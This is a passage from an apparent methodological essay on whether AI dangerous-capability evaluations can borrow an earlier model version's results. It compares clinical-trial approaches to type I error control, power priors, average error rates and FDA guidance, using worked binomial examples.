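| Counted in full | 3 or more | 0.09% | 93% |

Without borrowing, the design breaks a 5% limit on false alarms, which are the type I errors here. With borrowing, it meets the limit easily, but the old results also make it pass about three-quarters of the models at the threshold, or nearly all of them if the evaluator counts the old results in full. Someone who checked only the type I error rate would wrongly conclude that borrowing had fixed the test.

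A limit on false alarms cannot certify safety, because a test that never raises an alarm also meets it. Borrowing results from a predecessor that looked harmless raises the number of successes needed to trigger an alarm, so it seldom causes a test to exceed such a limit. A developer could truthfully report a type I error rate of 1.6% for a design that gives almost no protection.

An evaluation needs 89 attempts, with up to four successes allowed, to keep both error rates below 5% for models with true success rates of 2% and 10%. At the average cost of AISI's cyber runs, those attempts would cost less than $900 in total, so holding the error rate fixed is expensive only where attempts cost far more.

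### A fair comparison, and a large simulation

Borrowing usually raises power and the error rate together, so comparing a borrowing design with an ordinary 5% test makes the design look better than it is. In *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2023) propose calculating the borrowing design's actual error rate, then comparing its power with that of a test that ignores the old data but is allowed the same error rate. They call this second test the "test calibrated to borrowing". In the ten-attempt example, the rule "pass with at most one success in ten" has exactly the same error rate and power as the power prior, without using any old data.

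Fauvel and colleagues made this comparison using six drugs with results in adults. They simulated new trials, mostly in children, varying the sample size and true effect, and ran 56 combinations of method and setting in each design.

Borrowing can raise power, but it can also raise the error rate. In trials of a drug against nausea after surgery, with 47 patients per arm, pooling the adult and child data raised power from 11% to 60%. But in four of the six case studies, methods that borrowed in full declared a useless drug effective 77% to 100% of the time. When the borrowing methods were compared with a test allowed the same error rate, 93.6% of the differences in power were smaller than one percentage point.

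The largest gain in power was 10.9 points, for a lupus drug, under a power prior whose discount depends on an equivalence test. Fauvel and colleagues give two reasons why this does not contradict the theorem. First, they compared the design with the standard test, which had 57% power, while the most powerful test would have had 85% if the response rate in the control arm were known. Second, the borrowing design's error rate was 3.1% only at the control rate they had assumed. It rose to 5.5% when the true rate differed by up to five points, and the gain fell to at most 1.7 points when the comparison test was allowed the same error rate. In an asthma case study, gains of up to 5 points remained after a similar check, but no method had more power than the most powerful test with the control arm's characteristics known.

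The losses were larger. Test-then-pool lost up to 28 points of power in the smallest trials of the nausea drug, but only 0.1 points in the largest. Methods that switch borrowing on or off after testing whether the old and new data agree did worst when the new sample was small, which is also when an evaluator would most want to borrow.

### When the old results are not fixed

The proof depends on treating the old results as fixed. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* concedes that borrowing can raise power under strict error control if the old data are also treated as random and come from the same distribution as the new. In the running example, a model whose true rate had always been 10% would have scored 2 or fewer in the first 100 attempts only about 0.2% of the time, so false reassurance about such a model is very rare when counted over both tests.

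This protects only against a model that was dangerous from the start and has not changed. The evaluator already has the old score and is running a new test because training may have changed the model. If the old results are treated as random draws around their own true value, borrowing can even reduce power. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues simulated a trial with 25 new observations and 20 old ones at half weight, in which the old treatment had no effect and the new one did. Power was 57% with borrowing and 65% for a test without borrowing at the same error rate.

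### Comparisons with a control arm

Drug trials more often borrow data for a control arm, and there borrowing can improve both error rates at once. In an example from Viele and colleagues, 65 of 100 patients in an old control arm responded, and the new trial has 200 patients in each arm. If the true response rate in the new control arm is between about 61% and 67%, a range they call the "sweet spot", pooling gives both more power and fewer type I errors than ignoring the old data. If the true rate is lower, the old results make the control arm look too good, so the trial is more likely to miss an effective drug. If it is higher, they make the control arm look too bad, and the chance of approving a useless drug rises from the intended 2.5% towards 20% as the true control rate approaches 80%.

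The sweet spot exists because the null hypothesis no longer has a single boundary value. "The drug is no better than the control" is true whether both response rates are 50%, 65% or 80%. A test without borrowing can keep its error rate at or below the limit in all these cases, but the error rate of a test with borrowing depends on which case is true.

Nobody knows the true control rate, so a strict limit on the error rate has to hold in the worst case. Kopp-Schneider (2025), in *Bayesian borrowing in clinical trial test decisions*, gives an example with dynamic borrowing. Without borrowing, the test has a 2.5% error rate and 78% power. Borrowing raises the worst-case error rate to 4.7%, but a test without borrowing has 86% power if it is allowed that same rate. She concludes that borrowing for a control arm typically loses a little power when both tests are held to the same worst-case error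 rate. Someone who trusts that the old and new control groups are similar can gain power by borrowing, but gives up the guarantee that the limit holds for every true control rate.

Some AI evaluations also have control arms, such as trials that compare people who can use a model with people who have only the internet. If the null is that the model gives dangerous help, the risk is the opposite of that in a drug trial, because old control results that are too high hide the model's help and give false reassurance. Expectations about a control arm can be badly wrong. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, only about a third as many people in the internet group finished as the plan had expected.

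### Several tests at once

The theorem does not cover decisions that depend on several success rates. Basket trials, for example, test one drug in several groups of patients at the same time, often with different tumours. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (Sauer, Ritz and Kieser, 2026) shows with two groups that no uniformly most powerful test exists. The most powerful test uses only the first group's data if the drug works only in that group, but pools the data if the drug works equally well in both. No single test can do both, so borrowing between groups can increase power in some situations but reduce it in others.

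Pooling results across an evaluation suite can likewise help a model with low success rates pass, but it can also let through a model that is dangerous in only one domain. Suppose a developer tests a model for biological and cyber capabilities with 29 attempts each. If the domains are tested separately and no successes are allowed in either, a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts in both passes only 31% of the time. If the evaluator pools the 58 attempts and allows one success in total, that model passes 68% of the time. A model with a 10% success rate in both passes only 1.7% of the time, which is well within the limit. But a model with a 10% success rate in biology that never succeeds at the cyber tasks passes 20% of the time, because the one allowed success can be in biology.

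A model is dangerous if it reaches the threshold in any one domain, so the probability of false reassurance has to stay below 5% in each domain, whatever the model's results in the others. An evaluation suite therefore resembles a basket trial that requires error control in every group, and Sauer and colleagues advise against borrowing in such trials. Even without this requirement, they found borrowing less useful as trials grew. In their two scenarios with many groups and many patients (nine groups with 207 patients, and 20 groups with 480), every target they optimised for led to a design with no borrowing. However, they studied only one borrowing method, and it does not limit how much a group can borrow.

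The case is simpler when a suite's many tasks all measure one capability. If the threshold applies to the average success rate over those tasks, there is only one rate and one threshold, so the binomial proof applies, at least approximately. The theorem then covers an earlier version's results as outside data. The exception for basket trials concerns groups tested together, so it does not justify borrowing from an earlier release.

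Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth write that those who want to borrow must "give up the desire for strict type I error control", and they think this is often worth doing. A new drug, like a new model, has only one true success rate, and if the old data are a good guide to it, borrowing makes a wrong decision less likely. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, accept the same trade-off and look for principled reasons to allow a higher error rate. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, such a reason would have to come from evidence about how much models change between versions, because the old score alone is not enough.

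## Second position: allow a limited, stated rise in error

Supporters of the second position think using relevant old data is worth a higher rate of false reassurance, provided that the evaluator states the maximum rate in advance and justifies it. Burger, Gerlinger and colleagues (2021), statisticians from companies, universities and a medicines agency, take this view of some drug trials in *The use of external controls*. They suggest that regulators might accept looser control of type I errors in exchange for more power when a disease is rare and patients badly need a treatment.

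### What a higher limit buys

Suppose an evaluator raises the limit on false reassurance from 5% to 10% and keeps the threshold at a 10% success rate. If the rule allows up to two successes, the shortest acceptable test falls from 61 attempts to 52. In 52 attempts, a model at the threshold has no successes 0.4% of the time, one 2.4% of the time and two 6.8% of the time, for a total of 9.7%. With 51 attempts the total is 10.4%, just over the limit.

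| Successes allowed | Attempts needed, 5% limit | Attempts needed, 10% limit | Passes a model at 2%, 5% limit | Passes a model at 2%, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 22 | 56% | 64% |
| 1 | 46 | 38 | 77% | 82% |
| 2 | 61 | 52 | 88% | 91% |

The shorter tests have slightly more power, because a harmless model has fewer chances to succeed by luck, but they also pass more models that are at or above the threshold. Of 1,000 models exactly at the threshold, about 97 would pass the 52-attempt test, compared with 49 for the 61-attempt test. For models with a true success rate of 15%, the rate of false reassurance rises from 0.3% to 1.1%.

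Running nine fewer attempts would save about $90 at the average cost of AISI's cyber runs, which is too little to justify doubling the error rate.

This calculation does not use the earlier version's score. An evaluator testing a developer's first model could also choose a 10% limit and would need the same 52 attempts. As the no-gain theorem implies, the evaluator needs fewer attempts because the limit is looser, and the old data are only the reason for loosening it.

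One way to judge that reason is to work out how much worse the limit implies one error is than the other. *Robust Incorporation of Historical Information with Known Type I Error Rate Inflation* (Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider, 2022) treats a test's significance level as the loss from a type II error divided by the combined loss from both errors. A 5% limit then implies that a false reassurance is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 10% limit implies that it is nine times as bad. A good score from an earlier version can justify the higher limit only by making danger less probable, since it does not make a dangerous model any less harmful. On this reading, the score would have to cut the odds of danger by about half.

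### Letting the old results set the level

Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider also propose a rule for choosing the new limit. It applies to trials with a single arm, which resemble a test of one model against a threshold:

level = (1 − w) × ordinary level + w × level under full borrowing

The evaluator first calculates the type I error rate (the rate of false reassurance) of a Bayesian test that counts the old data in full. In the running example, where the earlier version succeeded on 2 of 100 tasks, such a test with 61 new attempts would pass a model with up to seven successes, and its type I error rate would be 74%. The evaluator then chooses w, the share of the rise from 5% to 74% that is acceptable, and runs an ordinary test at the resulting level. A 10% ceiling on the error rate corresponds to a w of only about 0.07, so the old data has little influence even when the usual error rate is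 doubled.

In the dynamic version, w depends on the new data. The evaluator analyses the results twice, once with the prior from the old data and once with a prior of equal strength centred on the new data. The weight w is 1 minus the difference between the two posterior probabilities, so it is near 1 when the two analyses agree. Because w now varies with the results, the formula for the error rate no longer gives the true rate. Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider therefore add a hard cap, which the evaluator uses whenever the formula gives a higher level. The error rate then cannot exceed the cap, however misleading the old data are.

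Their binomial example tests whether a response rate exceeds 30%, using an old trial in which 20 of 40 patients responded. They look for the smallest new trial with 80% power, averaged over the true rates that the old data make plausible. Without the old data, the trial needs 71 patients. With the dynamic rule and a cap of 15%, it needs 34 and has a maximum error rate of 11%. With full borrowing, it needs one patient but succeeds whatever happens to that patient, so its error rate is 100%.

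### Moving the level when there is a control arm

Because error rates in a trial with a control arm depend on the unknown control rate, Calderazzo and colleagues let the significance level move with the observed conflict between the old and new control arms. They first calculate κ_B, the level at which an ordinary test would reach the same decision as a Bayesian test with full borrowing, given the new control result. They then keep it within two bounds:

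level = max(min(κ_B, upper bound), lower bound)

and run the ordinary test at that level. Their simulations use an ordinary level of 2.5% with bounds of 1% and 7.5%. The upper bound limits type I errors. The lower bound limits the loss of power when the old data would make the test too strict. The upper bound has to be higher than the ordinary level, because otherwise the rule could only make the test stricter and would always lose power.

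A second version of the rule also phases out the old data as the conflict grows. It replaces κ_B with

κ_B^(1 − v) × κ^v, where v = min((d/t)^p, 1)

Here κ is the ordinary level, and d is the gap between the old and new control means, measured in the standard deviations expected if nothing had changed. The number t sets where borrowing ends, and p sets how suddenly it ends. With t = 4, old data that lie four standard deviations from the new data no longer count.

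With 20 patients per arm and old controls that match the new ones, both versions raise power from 80% to 88% and lower the type I error rate from 2.5% to 1.8%. This is the "sweet spot" that Viele and colleagues described. When Calderazzo and colleagues gave every method the same maximum error rate, their rules lost the least power relative to the most powerful test but did not exceed its power.

Someone still has to choose the bounds, and Calderazzo and colleagues say that in practice the sponsor and the regulator should do this together. In a case study with placebo data from six earlier trials, they looked at control means between roughly the 10th and 90th percentiles of the prior. Full borrowing gave error rates between 0.2% and 7% in that range, and they used these figures as the bounds. The 7% bound therefore depends on a belief about how far the control mean could plausibly move, but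 the rule enforces it even if that belief is wrong.

### Checking for conflict halfway, or tuning the discount

In *A practical Bayesian adaptive design incorporating data from historical controls*, Psioda, Soukup and Ibrahim (2018) propose deciding partway through a trial whether to borrow old control data. Their fixed-borrowing adaptive design starts with a power prior built from those data. At an interim analysis, the researchers measure how much the new data conflict with this prior. If the conflict is small, they stop early and analyse the results with the power prior. If it is large, they discard the old data, continue to the planned end and use a noninformative prior. Psioda and colleagues calibrate the stopping rule by simulation to keep the maximum type I error rate below a reasonable limit and power above a reasonable minimum. Their example is a trial of the heart risks of a diabetes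 drug, with controls borrowed from an earlier trial called SAVOR.

In a simple version for the running example, the evaluator looks at the results after 26 attempts. If the new version has not succeeded once, it passes with the help of the old results, since 26 failures would not quite be enough under a flat prior. If it has succeeded at least once, the evaluator ignores the earlier version, continues to 61 attempts and allows two successes in total. A model at the threshold passes 9.4% of the time. A model with a 2% success rate passes 90% of the time and needs about 40 attempts on average. Even one success has to count as conflict with the old results, because allowing one success in 26 attempts would by itself let through a quarter of models at the threshold. Here too, an evaluator with no old data could get the same error rates by following the same plan.

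Psioda and colleagues also argue that borrowing is justified only if the statistical model adjusts for differences between the old and new patients. In an AI evaluation, the corresponding differences would be in the tasks, prompts, tools and token budgets given to the two versions.

*Dynamic borrowing through empirical power priors that control type I error* (2018) describes another way to control the error when there is a single old dataset. The discount factor in an empirical power prior depends on how well the old data predict the new, and the researcher tunes this relationship until the type I error rate meets the target. Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider object that the resulting weight has no simple interpretation in terms of extra error, whereas their own w is the accepted share of the rise. Tuning also cannot lower the 35% minimum rate of false reassurance in a ten-attempt test.

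### How far error rises in practice

Burger and colleagues report that, in simulations, dynamic borrowing designs with a nominal type I error rate of 5% can have a worst-case rate of 7% to 10%. These figures make a 10% ceiling look realistic, but they depend on how much conflict the simulations included.

Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, simulated a new trial with 200 patients and an old one with 500. They gradually increased the difference between the two populations, including the difference in how well the treatment worked. The nominal error rate was 2.5%.

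| Method | Highest type I error rate as populations diverge | Lowest power when populations match |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 2.7% | 40% |
| Naive pooling | 100% | 89% |
| Power prior, a0 = 0.5 | 98% | 77% |
| Robust MAP prior | 8.1% | 74% |
| Commensurate prior | 4.2% | 41% |
| Kimura and Tamano's method | 2.7% | 77% |

Fixed discounts fail almost completely under large shifts, while the robust MAP prior raises the error rate to roughly three times the nominal rate. The commensurate prior keeps the error rate closer to nominal but gains almost no power.

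Kimura and Tamano's own method starts from a stated limit on the Wasserstein distance between the old and new populations. This distance measures how much one distribution would have to change to become the other. For success rates, a limit of ρ means the two rates differ by at most ρ. The method subtracts the largest bias that such a difference could cause, then chooses the amount of borrowing that gives the most power in the worst case. It controls the error rate in large samples for any shift within the limit. In the simulations above, they set the limit at 1.5 times the distance they estimated from the data.

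Mariani, Golchi and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing*, openly accept a higher error rate and set no numerical cap on it. Their design analyses the data several times as they accumulate, and each time gives two thresholds for the posterior odds. One reproduces the ordinary test exactly, and the other would be right if there were no old data. Comparing them shows how much the old data are changing the decision.

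In a simple example with a fixed prior worth 120 observations, the type I error rate at the third look rises from 4.4% to 16.7%, and power rises from 81% to 95%. An ordinary test of the same 300 observations also has about 95% power when its type I error rate is set to 16.7%.

Mariani and colleagues' main example is a planned trial of treatments to prevent tuberculosis, with a nominal error rate of 5%. Without a bound on borrowing, the prior is worth about 1,390 observations at the first decision, when the trial itself has 200. This gives 99% power but severely inflates the type I error rate. They therefore limit the prior to the size of the current sample. With this limit, final power is 97%, compared with 79% for the ordinary test, and the error rate is only slightly above 5%.

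That result looks better than it is, because the error rate is not a worst case over all control rates. The simulated incidence under the reference treatment was 0.1%, the same figure assumed for the main old source, an earlier phase of the trial whose results were not yet available.

The limit on the prior is still a useful safeguard. If the evaluator in the running example makes only ten new attempts, the limit allows at most ten old attempts to count, which is a discount of 0.1. Even if all ten new attempts failed, the probability that the new version is below the threshold would be less than 0.9, so no model could pass.

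### What the ceiling assumes about drift

One objection is that nobody can cap the worst-case error without a bound on drift. Kimura and Tamano themselves note that strictly controlling error for every possible difference between old and new data forces the borrowing weight to zero.

The objection is a strong one for comparisons with a control arm. Calderazzo and colleagues address it with rules that bound the significance level for every possible control result. Kimura and Tamano rely instead on their stated limit, and in their real-data example the choice of limit greatly changes the result. In an old trial for colorectal cancer, 36.7% of control patients responded, compared with 12.8% in the new one. With a limit of zero, their method borrows the equivalent of 294 old patients and cuts the estimated benefit of the new drug from 15.6 to 6.5 percentage points. With a limit of 5 points it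 borrows 12, and with 10 points or more it borrows none. A limit of zero is hard to defend when the observed gap is almost 24 points, though Kimura and Tamano present that result as a good balance between efficiency and validity.

A test against a fixed threshold avoids this problem because its calculation uses only the new attempts. The 52-attempt test passes at most 9.7% of dangerous models, however much training has changed them. Drift does affect the decision to accept a 10% error rate, because a good score from an earlier version makes danger less likely only if versions do not change too much.

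A firm bound on drift could save more attempts than a looser error limit does. After 2 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the earlier version's success rate is 6.2%. If the rate could never rise by more than 3.8 points from one version to the next, the evaluator could pass the new version without testing it. If it could rise by up to 5 points, nine new attempts without a success would be enough to pass it. If the new version were dangerous, the earlier rate would then have been at least 5%, and the chance of seeing both the old score and nine new failures would be at most 4.6%. That figure covers both tests together; once the old score is known, a model at the threshold still passes the second test 39% of the time. With a bound of 8 points, the evaluator would need 25 attempts, only four fewer than with no bound.

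## Third position: judge the design by its average error

Evaluators can seldom justify a firm bound on drift, which would rule out large changes altogether, but they may have some idea of how likely a large change is. Supporters of the third position want to use that information. They argue that if an earlier version's results are relevant to the new one, evaluators should ask how often a pass would be wrong across all the success rates the new version might plausibly have, rather than at the single worst rate.

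### What a type I error rate leaves out

An evaluator who has just passed a model wants to know the chance that it is dangerous, which can differ greatly from the test's type I error rate. The strict test of 61 attempts, with up to two successes allowed, passes 4.9% of models at the 10% threshold and 88% of models with a 2% success rate. If nine in ten new versions were at the threshold and the rest at 2%, 34% of passes would be wrong. If only one in a hundred were at the threshold, fewer than 0.1% of passes would be wrong, even though the test and its type I error rate would be the same.

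Arjas and Gasbarra (2023), in *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?*, propose replacing the type I error rate with the "False Discovery Probability", the chance that a positive conclusion, once reached, is false. They regard a Bayesian analysis tuned to a type I error limit as an inconsistent hybrid of two theories. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports a similar complaint from the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that decision-makers need the probability that a drug works given the data, and that long-run type I error rates do not provide it.

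Arjas and Gasbarra also object that the type I error rate depends on how often someone looks at the data. Suppose an evaluator starts from a flat prior, checks the results after every attempt up to the 60th, and passes the model as soon as the posterior probability of danger falls below 5%. That can happen after 28 attempts with no successes, 45 with one or 60 with two. A model at the threshold passes 9.8% of the time, so a classical statistician would demand a stricter cutoff. But the posterior probability of danger is below 5% whenever a model passes, so if the flat prior is a fair description of new versions, fewer than 5% of passes are wrong, however often the evaluator looks.

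### Several kinds of average

To average an error rate, an evaluator has to state how likely each possible true success rate is. That distribution is the design prior, and simulations draw their true rates from it. The analysis prior is instead used to analyze the results, so it determines which results lead to a pass.

Take the rule "pass with at most 1 success in 10", which came from counting the earlier version's 2 successes in 100 at half weight. The simplest useful design prior has two values. The new version either stays at 2%, where the rule passes it 98.4% of the time, or jumps to 20%, where the rule passes it 37.6% of the time. If q is the chance of a jump, the share of passes that are wrong is

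0.376q ÷ (0.376q + 0.984(1 − q))

With a 10% chance of a jump, 4% of passes are wrong. With a 50% chance, 28% are.

| Measure | Jump has a 10% chance | Jump has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Type I error rate at the threshold | 74% | 74% |
| Average type I error rate | 38% | 38% |
| Chance that the new version is dangerous and passes | 3.8% | 19% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 4% | 28% |
| Bayesian power | 98% | 98% |

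The average type I error rate is the chance of passing, averaged over the dangerous part of the design prior. Here that part is a single value, 20%, so the chance of a jump does not affect the error rate. Bayesian power is the chance of passing averaged over the harmless part, though some statisticians average it over the whole design prior. FDA also uses the "probability of a correct decision", which it describes as the proportion of positive conclusions that are right. In this example it is 96% or 72%, so 4% or 28% of passes are wrong.

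Psioda and Ibrahim (2019), in *Bayesian clinical trial design using historical data that inform the treatment effect*, propose limiting the average type I error rate. For a test against a threshold, it is

∫ P(pass | p) × π₀(p) dp

where π₀ is the design prior restricted to dangerous success rates and rescaled so that its total is 1. The ordinary type I error rate is a special case. *Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs* (2026) proves for normally distributed data that the two are equal if π₀ puts all its weight on the threshold and the analysis prior is non-informative.

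These measures can point in opposite directions. The next table keeps the same rule and changes only the design prior.

| Design prior for the new version | Chance of danger before the test | Average type I error rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old results in full, Beta(3, 99) | 0.2% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Old results at half weight, Beta(2, 50) | 3% | 66% | 2% |
| Half-and-half mixture of Beta(2, 50) and flat | 47% | 12% | 10% |
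| Flat | 90% | 10% | 51% |

Under the flat prior, most dangerous models have success rates far above 10% and almost never pass, which brings the average type I error rate down to 10%. But the same prior makes a dangerous model so likely before testing that about half of all passes are wrong. If the old results count in full, dangerous versions are very rare, but nearly all of them are just above the threshold, where the rule fails most often. A developer could therefore report a low average type I error rate by assuming that any dangerous model would be extremely dangerous. The share of passes that are wrong is harder to lower this way, because it also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

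### What the average guarantees

If the design prior and the analysis prior are the same, a cutoff on the posterior probability automatically limits the share of wrong passes. Under Beta(2, 50), the new version fails all ten attempts with probability 0.70, which leaves a 1.3% chance of danger. It succeeds once with probability 0.24, which leaves a 4.9% chance. The share of wrong passes is the weighted average of the two:

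(0.70 × 1.3% + 0.24 × 4.9%) ÷ 0.94 ≈ 2.2%

An average of numbers below 5% is also below 5%, so establishing the limit requires no simulation. Arjas and Gasbarra's False Discovery Probability stays within its limit for the same reason.

The guarantee weakens when the two priors differ. Röver (2025) gives an example in the lecture slides *Calibrated borrowing*, using 95% Bayesian intervals, a standard normal prior and nine observations. The interval contains the true value 96.1% of the time if that value is 0, but only 85.6% if it is 3. The average over the prior is 95%. If true values really come from a distribution twice as wide as the prior, the average falls to 91.4%.

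In the two-value example the mismatch is much more serious. Beta(2, 50) gives the new version a 3% chance of being dangerous, so an evaluator who uses it to analyse results expects about 2% of passes to be wrong. If half of all new versions jump to 20%, 28% of passes are wrong.

### The melanoma design

Psioda and Ibrahim demonstrate their method on a follow-up trial for high-risk melanoma, a skin cancer. Psioda's doctoral dissertation, *Statistical Methods for Bayesian Clinical Trial Design and DNA Methylation Deconvolution* (2016), gives figures for an earlier version of the design. The old trial, E1684, compared the drug interferon alfa-2b with standard care after surgery. Psioda used data from the 166 patients whose cancer had returned in nearby lymph nodes, who had 114 events (relapses or deaths). The drug appeared to lower the rate of events by about 23%, which was promising enough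 to justify a second trial, but the 95% interval ran from a 47% fall to an 11% rise, so the result was too weak to replace one.

The null hypothesis was that the drug does not help. Psioda split the old trial's posterior at "no effect", using the harmful side as the null design prior and the beneficial side as the design prior for calculating Bayesian power. For each possible size of the new trial, Psioda looked for the largest discount factor that kept the average type I error rate at 2.5%, using 500,000 simulated trials per setting.

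| True effects in the null design prior | Discount factor a0 with 500 events | Events needed for about 80% Bayesian power |
|---|---|---|
| No effect only | 0 | 800 |
| From no effect to a 10% higher risk | 0.78 | 550 |
| Any harm, weighted by the old trial's posterior | 1 | 500 |

The first row repeats the no-gain theorem's result that the design can borrow practically nothing when all the weight is on the boundary. In the other rows, the null design prior includes harmful drugs. These rarely succeed in the trial, so they lower the average error, and the design can borrow more before that average reaches 2.5%.

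The saving of 300 events depends on that averaging. By a normal approximation, a drug with no effect would succeed about 7% of the time in the 500-event design with full borrowing. An ordinary test of 500 events at a 7% significance level would do equally well without old data. Averaging leaves in place the extra error that the second position openly accepts, but it offers a reason for accepting it, which is that a treatment exactly at the boundary is only one possibility.

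Bayesian power is also harder to achieve than the usual kind. When Psioda assumed that the drug's true effect equalled the old estimate, 450, 350 and 310 events were enough for the three rows. Averaging over the old posterior requires a larger trial because it allows for the possibility that the old trial overestimated the effect by chance. In *BayesPPDSurv*, Shen, Psioda and Ibrahim (2024) describe software for these calculations, rerun the published melanoma design, and also find that the averaged rates are often lower than the rates for a single fixed effect.

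Psioda and Ibrahim also compared ways of borrowing in their simulations. When every method had to meet the same type I error requirement, a simple power prior with a fixed discount was as efficient as normalized power priors and robust mixture priors. This is unsurprising for a count of successes, because methods that produce the same passing rule have the same average error and power. An evaluator who adopts the third position therefore has little reason to use a complicated prior to gain efficiency, and a fixed discount is easier for outsiders to check.

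According to Psioda, FDA's centre for medical devices was willing in 2016 to consider designs that controlled an average type I error rate, provided the old data were of high quality. It might also cap the ordinary rate, for example at twice the limit for the average. A similar pair of limits would stop an AI developer from relying on the average alone. With a 5% limit on the average and a 10% cap on the ordinary rate, no model could pass on ten attempts, because any rule that lets a model pass after ten attempts has an ordinary rate of at least 35%.

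### FDA's three ways to set a success criterion

In its draft guidance of January 2026, FDA accepts that some Bayesian drug trials need not meet a type I error limit. A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts and c is the required probability. For the running example, the corresponding criterion is Pr(p < 10%) > 0.95. FDA describes three ways to choose the numbers.

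One approach is to limit the chance of any false positive among the trial's main tests to 0.025, one-sided, as in conventional drug trials. The FDA considers this appropriate when Bayesian methods are used to run a complex adaptive design and do not combine sources of information. It may also suit designs with non-informative priors. In a model evaluation, the 2.5% limit would require 36 failures in a row, compared with 29 at 5%.

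Another approach is to read the posterior directly. If the posterior probability that a drug works is 0.98, the probability that it does not is 0.02, and the decision depends on whether 2% is small enough in the circumstances. The FDA considers this appropriate for analyses that borrow external data, provided the prior reflects those data accurately and comprehensively. In the running example, with a cutoff of 0.975, the new version would pass after ten failures (posterior probability 0.987) but not after a single success (0.951).

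The last approach is to weigh consequences. FDA suggests that a success criterion could minimise the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones, and could take account of safety, the seriousness of the disease and the other treatments available. In a model evaluation, if a false reassurance is R times as bad as a false alarm, passing the model is the better choice only when the posterior probability of danger is below 1/(1 + R). This threshold is the familiar 5% when R is 19 and 1% when R is 99. At 1%, even ten failures in a row would not be enough to pass the model, because they leave a 1.3% chance of danger under Beta(2, 50). The harms these evaluations concern are severe enough that they could easily justify an R of 99.

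A sponsor (the company running the trial) may leave out the type I error calibration only if FDA agrees. The sponsor then reports Bayesian power, the probability of a correct decision and similar measures, each calculated under several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. FDA adds that the analysis prior has more influence when the sample is small. A ten-attempt test that borrows the equivalent of 50 old attempts is an extreme case of this.

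The guidance does not bind FDA or companies. *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"* (Friede and Röver, 2026) still cited it as a draft several months later.

### REBYOTA

FDA's main example of borrowing from an earlier trial of the same drug is REBYOTA, a product made from donated gut microbes. It prevents repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that commonly causes diarrhoea after antibiotic treatment. The phase 3 trial was randomised, double-blind and placebo-controlled, and its primary analysis used a Bayesian model that included data from the manufacturer's earlier placebo-controlled phase 2 trial. FDA approved the product in 2022 and states that this analysis supported its effectiveness.

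The case shows that a regulator will let old results about the treatment itself, not just a control arm, count towards a main conclusion. The new trial still had its own placebo group, so the borrowed data added to a full experiment.

Borrowing from phase 2 is risky if the earlier trial's good result was due to chance. *A Bayesian predictive framework for adaptive interim-analysis timing with robust borrowing* (2026) simulates cancer trials in which phase 3 borrows from phase 2. When the drug had looked good in phase 2 but had no effect in phase 3, a prior with no protection against conflict between the two phases raised the false positive rate substantially, and more so when the phase 2 trial was larger. A robust mixture prior kept the rate close to that of a standard design without borrowing.

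REBYOTA is also an easier case than a new AI model because both trials tested the same product. A phase 2 trial can overstate a product's effect by chance, but a larger trial makes this less likely. A new model version has had further training, and more testing of the earlier version can't show what that training did.

### May an evaluator hold the old score fixed?

Friede and Röver's paper replies to Calderazzo and colleagues, who let the significance level vary within fixed bounds when a trial borrows control data. To find the error rate, Calderazzo and colleagues assume a true mean for the control group, hold the old control result fixed, and let only the new results vary. Friede and Röver question what this calculation represents. In the basic model, the old and new control groups share one true mean. If the whole process were repeated many times with that mean fixed, the old result would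 vary too. Holding the old result fixed while moving the true mean away from it describes a case where the model is wrong.

In the example Friede and Röver discuss, the standard errors of the new and old control means are 0.22 and 0.32. If both groups share a mean, the gap between the two results has a standard deviation of 0.39 and should rarely exceed 0.77. They consider larger gaps suspicious in themselves. They also consider the extreme case of the method, in which all the data are held fixed along with the true effect. An ordinary significance test would then either reject the null hypothesis or not, so its "error rate" would be 0 or 1, which nobody would consider a defect of the test.

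Supporters of this position would rather change the model than the significance level. An analyst who doubts that old and new controls are alike can give the old data a separate mean, add a parameter for the difference between them, or use heavy-tailed distributions that give the new data more weight when the two disagree. Röver recommends averaging the error over the true value and both sets of data, or over only the true value and the new data once the old data are known, and then checking how the results change under different design priors. The slides give the answer "your model would be wrong anyway" to the question of how a design performs if the true rate is 0.70 and the old data always show 0.65.

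The 74% figure for the running example is calculated with the old score fixed at 2 in 100 and the true rate fixed at 10%. That combination would be very strange if both versions had the same success rate. It is no longer paradoxical if the evaluator gives each version its own rate, as Friede and Röver suggest for old and new controls. It then describes a harmless model that further training has made dangerous, which is the change the evaluation is meant to detect.

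Their criticism therefore has less force here than in a trial whose old and new control groups receive the same treatment. The 74% is a sound figure for what happens if the new version has reached the threshold, but it doesn't measure how likely that is. An evaluator does need a design prior to estimate that likelihood.

### Who chooses the prior

The number of attempts an average-error design saves depends almost entirely on the design prior. Suppose the evaluator passes a model only if it never succeeds, and wants fewer than 5% of passes to be wrong. Suppose also that the new version's success rate either stays at 2% or jumps.

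| Chance of a jump | Attempts needed if jumps go to 20% | If jumps go to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 |
| 50% | 15 | 35 |

The strict design with no successes allowed needs 29 attempts whatever the chance of a jump. Averaging can cut this to four, but can also raise it to 35 when half of all new versions are at the threshold, because a pass is then less trustworthy. Someone who adopts the third position has to accept the longer test when the evidence supports it.

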